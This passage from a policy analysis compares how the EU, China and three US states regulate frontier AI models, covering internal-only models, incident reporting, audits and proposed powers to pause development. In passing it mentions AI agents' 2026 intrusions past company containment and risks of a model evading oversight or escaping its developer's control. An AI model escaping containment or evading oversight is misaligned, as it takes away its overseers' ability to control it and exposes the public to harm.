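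Releasing a model in stages is particularly useful when its weights will become public, because the developer cannot strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model after that. It gives little protection, though, if the developer will go ahead with the last stage on a fixed date whatever testers find.

Tests by outsiders suggest that many Chinese models still have weak safeguards. In tests by the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. That account comes from a Just Security commentary hostile to Chinese models, and the American government has an interest in the result. But the Chinese think tank that ranked loss of control as a lower priority also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards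 against misuse for cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, so it is hard to dismiss the American finding as rivalry.

China may eventually regulate the release of open-weight models according to risk. The Jamestown Foundation expects that officials may introduce "tiered governance" for them. Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, have proposed three tiers based on a model's abilities and how far it could spread, with a permanent centre to assess the risks. They do not think open models urgently need regulation now, but they warn that a jump in abilities could quickly change that.

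### The main differences

The table covers binding duties unless it says otherwise.

| Question | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties? | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation by the Commission, for models on the EU market | Offering a service to the public, or exporting a listed technology |
| Must the developer test before release? | Yes, for systemic risks; the Code usually calls for outside evaluators as well | Yes, for public services with "public opinion" properties, but mainly for harmful content; tests for frontier risks are voluntary |
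| Do the duties cover internal use? | Partly, if the developer intends to market the model; purely internal use is largely exempt | The service rules do not apply, but ethics review may |
| Must it report incidents? | Yes, to the AI Office; the Code sets deadlines of two to 15 days | Yes, for serious cybersecurity incidents; guidance on AI emergencies is voluntary |
| Must it protect the weights? | Yes, for systemic-risk models | Only under general cybersecurity and data law |
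| Can it release the weights openly? | Yes, but the systemic-risk duties still apply | Yes, after registration if the technology is on the draft export list |
| Who can halt a model? | The Commission can restrict or recall a model on the market | The CAC can refuse or suspend a public service; its power over a model in a laboratory is unclear |

No Chinese rule in the table requires developers to test whether their models help people make weapons, whereas EU law requires this for systemic-risk models on the market. But if the CAC added frontier risks to its filing tests, it would have a stronger check before launch than the AI Office. The AI Office receives a report, but developers do not need its approval to release a model.

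### A dangerous model that stays inside the company

A developer might train a model that can break into almost any company's network, decide that it is too dangerous to sell, and keep it for its own staff. Thousands of copies could soon be writing code and running experiments. The model would still put the public at risk, because thieves could steal the weights, an employee could misuse them, or the model could break into outside systems during a task.

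Under the AI Act, a developer's duties depend heavily on how it intends to use its model. The Act excludes development work before release, and its recitals say that the duties should not apply to a model used only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

The exemption is weaker if the developer plans to sell the model later. The Commission's guidelines treat the systemic-risk duties as covering a model's whole life, starting with its main training run, so the developer would have to notify the Commission, assess the risks and secure the weights well before the launch. But managers who have decided not to sell the model can truthfully say they plan no launch, then change their minds a year later, after the riskiest period has passed without supervision.

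A regulator could also use the words "not essential" to argue that an internal model falls under the Act. If the model wrote most of the code for a chatbot that the company sells, or produced the training data for it, the regulator could say that the chatbot depends on the model. The company would answer that its engineers could have built the same product without help, only more slowly. The courts have had little chance to settle the point because the AI Office's powers are so new.

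If the model stole people's data, the theft would affect their rights, so the exemption might no longer apply. But by then the safeguards would have failed. If the developer were an American company that had never offered the model in Europe, the AI Office would also struggle to show that the Act had applied to it before the theft.

A developer can voluntarily apply its safety framework to models it has not put on the market. METR's example framework covers models that a company develops or uses as well as those it markets. A signatory that adopted such wording would have to test its internal models under its own rules, but the Commission might not be able to enforce a promise that goes beyond the Act.

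In China, the generative AI measures do not cover the model either, so the CAC may not know it exists. Framework 3.0 has guidelines for developers, but the company may disregard them. The export rules apply only if the company sends the technology abroad, for example to a foreign partner.

The trial measures on ethics review do cover laboratory work, so the company's ethics committee should examine the project. Outside experts would also have to review it if it counted as a highly autonomous decision system that puts safety or health at stake. A model that attacks hospital networks on its own might fit that description, although the drafters probably had machines such as driverless cars in mind. If it does not fit, only people chosen by the developer will review the project.

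Chinese officials could also summon the managers, who would be unwise to refuse a request to stop. An American developer could more easily take the Commission to court. But officials in either system can apply pressure only once they know about the model, and they would most likely learn of it from an employee or the victim of an attack.

The managers acted responsibly in deciding not to sell the model, but that decision also relieved them of most of the duties they would otherwise have had. The EU could close this gap without a new test of danger. Developers know roughly how much computing power a training run will need, so legislators could require notice and secure storage for every model trained with more than 10^25 operations, whether or not anyone intends to sell it.

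## Arguments over which design suits frontier risk

A duty to give notice of large training runs could go into a technical standard, a general AI law, or a short statute for frontier developers alone. Defenders of the three options disagree about how quickly the rules will need to change and how serious a mistake would be.

### The argument for pilots and standards

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

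1. Knowledge of frontier risk changes fast.
2. Regulators can revise standards faster than legislatures can revise statutes.
3. Trials reveal mistakes cheaply.
4. Governments should therefore deal with frontier risk through pilots and standards, at least until they know more.

There is good evidence that AI capabilities can change faster than statutes. In late 2025, *AI Safety in China #24* described PACEbench, a test in which seven frontier models attacked simulated computer networks. The models managed some simple tasks, but none got past real defences such as a web firewall, and the researchers concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS of American state bills with the AI Act and other frameworks, Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos in April 2026. The model had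 reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems. A statute that relied on the 2025 result would have been out of date within months.

But this only justifies keeping the details of testing out of a statute. A legislature can still require developers to test for severe risks and let a standards body or the developers choose the tests. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a similar point about American state laws, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right start for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

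The second premise is true of guidance but doubtful for standards with legal force. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread through China in early 2026, the industry ministry's vulnerability database published a warning on 5 February. By April, TC260 had drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the agent safely, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. But China's national standard for generative AI took effect 21 months after the release of the technical document it replaced. In Europe, the Digital Omnibus took eight months to amend the AI Act, while the first harmonised standard took 41 months.

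Regulators can also write a rule vaguely so that it rarely needs updating. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan observed that some Chinese requirements are so vague that officials can use them to force almost any change on a company. Developers cannot tell in advance what such a rule requires.

### Trial and error when one failure may be irreversible

The third premise is the weakest for frontier risk. A pilot works best when officials can contain or reverse the harm, as they could with stalled taxis in Wuhan. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor commissioned, warned in 2025 of "severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harms" (quoted in *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*). Officials cannot end a trial and recall an engineered pathogen that has spread or model weights that have leaked.

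A trial without an accident also proves little about rare disasters. Suppose developers release 100 models under supervision and no catastrophe follows. If each release carried a 3% risk, there would still be about a 5% chance of no catastrophe, because 0.97^100 ≈ 0.05. The clean record therefore rules out only risks above roughly 3% per release, at 95% confidence. To rule out a risk of one in 10,000, regulators would need about 30,000 releases without a catastrophe. Even this assumes that the releases are alike, whereas each new frontier model can do things its predecessors could not.

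A defender of pilots could reply that small failures usually come before large ones. The intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 revealed weaknesses in how companies contain their models without a catastrophe. Regulators should learn from such near misses, but they cannot count on getting a warning first, especially about a pathogen that someone builds in secret.

Releasing a model in stages makes a trial safer only if someone has the authority to stop between stages and the model stays isolated during the first tests, but the isolation failed in those intrusions.

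Pilots are much more useful for testing the regulators' own procedures. Officials could rehearse ordering a company to halt a model and time how long the company takes to obey. Such a trial could reveal serious mistakes without exposing the public to a dangerous model.

### The argument for a comprehensive law

The case for a comprehensive law also rests on the premises that severe risks call for mandatory duties for companies, that a government needs a legal basis to halt development, and that companies must keep their safety commitments when doing so becomes expensive.

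Companies' record on voluntary promises supports the first premise. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, in which only three of seven developers reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. It also cites a tracker of companies' promises from the 2024 Seoul summit, which gave Anthropic a B– and other leading developers a C or worse. These grades depend on the graders' criteria, but seven companies facing the same risks should not differ so much on whether they test for them.

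The second premise is also true, but the AI Act only partly provides such a basis. The Commission can restrict a model on the market, but a model that a company keeps internal may fall outside the Act. According to CSIS, even the European legislators who wanted the strictest rules never considered a mandatory power to shut models down.

A developer that has promised to delay a risky release may change its mind when a competitor launches first. A statute removes that choice, and because it also binds the competitor, a careful developer loses less by waiting.

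All three premises support a binding statute, but none explains why it should also regulate hiring software and medical devices. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, offers one reason, arguing that China's scattered rules suffer from poor coordination and unclear authority. A general law could cover AI from design to retirement and, like the AI Act, require a model's developer to give a hospital's supplier the information it needs. These advantages matter more for ordinary uses than for an attack that begins inside a laboratory.

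### Thresholds, reopening and the burden of ordinary uses

Critics of comprehensive law object that a computing threshold written into a statute soon becomes outdated. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, while most American frontier bills set the threshold at 10^26. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 and about fifteen between the two thresholds in May 2026. The true counts are probably higher because developers often keep their computing figures secret.

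Better training methods can also put dangerous abilities into smaller models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave this as a reason for vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and said that focusing on large models could create a false sense of security. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a "distilled" model, which learns from a larger model's output, an early version of New York's law covered such models. Legislators later removed the reference to distillation, which would not have covered small, powerful models made with other techniques.

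The AI Act deals with this problem better than the American laws because the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold. The threshold is therefore a weak objection to comprehensive law in particular, since a statute for frontier developers or a standard also needs some threshold.

A stronger objection to putting frontier duties in a broad law is that they can be changed when the law is reopened for other reasons. The EU reopened the AI Act in 2025 mainly because of its high-risk rules, but once a law is open, legislators can change any part of it. Complaints from thousands of companies that will never train a large model could therefore lead to changes in the frontier duties. A separate statute would at least avoid that risk.

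New York's legislature passed its frontier law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The final version replaced much of the text with language from California's law, which has no such ban, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators in both states also dropped compulsory outside evaluation from their bills before the final text.

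The main drawback of regulating ordinary uses of AI alongside frontier models is that it divides the attention of officials and legislators. If they spend two years arguing about machinery and job applications, they have less time for model weights. The legal burden is easy to overstate, because the EU AI Act does not require vendors of hiring software to meet the duties for systemic-risk models, or vice versa.

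### Statutes for frontier developers alone

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have each passed a narrow statute on catastrophic risk from frontier models, a design that neither China nor the EU has used. The Californian details below come from the law's text, AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Those for New York come mainly from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and BillTrack50. Those for Illinois come from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* and Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

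| Question | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the governor sign it? | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | July 2026 |
| When does it apply? | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Which models? | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
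| Who has the fullest duties? | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| How soon must they report a critical incident? | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| Must an outsider audit them every year? | No | No | Yes |
| What is the maximum fine? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

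SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

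A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how much outsiders were involved. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger.

Unlike the AI Act, SB 53 clearly covers models that a company uses only internally. The developer's framework must address internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal risk assessments, normally every three months. The managers in the earlier example, who decided not to sell their dangerous model, would still have to report its risks to the state.

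The state could do little with that information. SB 53 gives officials no power to halt a model, and none of the three laws contains the shutdown duty proposed in SB 1047. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, while the AI Act would allow a fine of €15 million.

A company can also weaken its own framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of the law codifies what large developers already claim to do. That is useful because a developer can now be fined for breaking its promises. But a developer under commercial pressure can rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Having to publish the change may deter some companies, but a determined one could lawfully lower its standard just before a risky release.

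The definition of a critical incident in California's SB 53 also has a gap, because it covers the theft of a model's weights only once the theft has led to death or injury. The EU's code of practice calls for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights, to be reported within five days. The theft can't be undone, so California may learn of it too late to warn anyone.

Illinois' audit goes further than anything in the other two states. Auditors will get access to the company, and the results must be public in some form, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. However, it is a compliance audit, so an auditor can confirm that a company followed its framework even if the framework allowed too much risk.

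### Is Western regulation comprehensive?

The American statutes are targeted rules, closer in form to China's rule on companion chatbots than to the AI Act, although elected legislatures passed them. They do not fit the contrast between targeted Chinese rules and comprehensive Western law that comparisons of China and the EU often turn into.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the three states' laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users there, which in effect means every major developer in the world. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard.

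CSIS thinks the American and European rules on large models developed together, with many of the same people involved. The states did not simply copy the European chapter. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led a working group on the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the code and the California report. The use of a compute threshold goes back to a 2023 order by President Biden.

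Congress may replace the state laws with a federal one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would block state rules on model development for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would go further than any state. It would require developers to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products. It would also let the government block the release of an unsafe model, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

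If Congress passed such a law, the United States would have a stronger check before release than the EU, even without a general AI law. If it passed only the part that overrides state laws, developers would have fewer duties than they have now.

### A Chinese proposal for a power to pause development

Zhou Hui, who led work on the academy's model AI law, has proposed a similar power for China. Zhou rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. Zhou argues that once China passes a comprehensive law, it should add a legal "safety valve" that lets the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that Zhou had in mind superintelligent systems that might threaten human survival, and wanted strict conditions to prevent abuse.

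The main reason to give a government the power to pause training runs is that wrongly pausing one does much less harm than wrongly allowing one. A mistaken three-month pause by the State Council would lose the developer time and money, but if the council let a dangerous model escape, it might not get a second chance. This supports pausing even when a catastrophe is unlikely, but not whenever someone can imagine one, because that standard would block every frontier model.

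A serious worry is that a government could use a vague safety power to punish a company for political reasons, which Chinese courts are badly placed to stop. The law could require evidence of a named dangerous ability, a finding by independent experts, and a short time limit with fresh evidence for each extension. The right to go to court in the American draft would be a better safeguard, but only where judges can rule against the government.

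The State Council would also have to know when to act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that China has no single body with both the skill to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results. Without such a body, the State Council would probably use its power to intervene only after an incident. A duty to notify the government of large training runs would at first help more than the power to stop them.

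Zhou's proposal has no official status, and Zhou concedes that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether China needs a general law. But the academy's latest outline of its model law calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response throughout a foundation model's life, so support for acting before release extends beyond Zhou's essay.

### What other countries could copy

A country without control over app stores and internet traffic like China's could copy China's filing forms but would struggle to block a foreign chatbot. It would also need staff who understand the models. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan warned that regulators with targeted rules but too little money and expertise would be outmatched by the companies they supervise.

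The AI Act depends more on the size of the EU's market. A developer that hands over documents to keep its European customers might leave a country of five million people that made the same demand. California has a large market and many of the developers' offices, which makes its law hard to avoid.

Smaller countries can still use other governments' work. A separate Illinois bill would treat developers as complying with part of its rules if they agreed to be bound by the safety requirements under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice (Illinois General Assembly). A small country could do the same and ask developers for the report they already send to the EU. This would add little work for developers, so they would have little reason to leave. But the country would depend on the EU to check whether the report was true.

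Test methods, definitions of incidents and protections for whistleblowers are the easiest parts to copy because they don't depend on a national firewall like China's or a market as large as the EU's, which has 450 million consumers.

### Checks between rival states

A country that pauses a dangerous project will worry that its rival has not. Domestic law cannot remove that worry, and diplomacy has so far done little to ease it. The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society, this is still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The talks lapsed after the US administration changed, and the May 2026 summit produced a plan for new talks.

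The Asia Society expects the American and Chinese governments to have trouble finding the right people to send to talks. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation can test models but cannot stop a release, and China's AI Safety and Development Association can do neither. Diplomats cannot tell whether a laboratory has kept an agreement they signed.

Standards are one place to start cooperating, because two countries can use the same test without having the same law. Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's AI safety group, has suggested exploring mutual recognition of evaluation results. China and the United States might start with tests of whether a model can help someone build biological or nuclear weapons, since neither government wants terrorists to have them. Tests for cyberattack abilities would be harder to share. An American order of June 2026 set up a voluntary programme that tests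 models for these abilities before release, using a classified benchmark.

Shared tests would not prove that a country had tested its most capable model. Inspectors would need access to the model to confirm this, and each side has reason to see a request for access as an attempt to steal technology. Even if a country reported its results honestly, they would not cover a second model in another building.

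If both countries had binding laws requiring developers to report large training runs and serious incidents, each government would at least have something to disclose to the other. Still, the other country might learn little. Under California's SB 53, for example, incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the yearly summary is anonymous.

In November 2025, an expert committee of China's World Internet Conference made a broader proposal for shared testing platforms, cross-border warnings, and emergency procedures under the United Nations that could include suspending experiments and halting deployment. The United States has since said that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate".

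The EU has an advantage over the US and China because the Commission can demand the weights of both American and Chinese models, provided the developers sell them in Europe. It could run the same tests on both and tell each government whether the other's models had passed. But the developers would have to trust it to keep their secrets safe, and it could not inspect the models that matter most to the two militaries, because the AI Act excludes those models.
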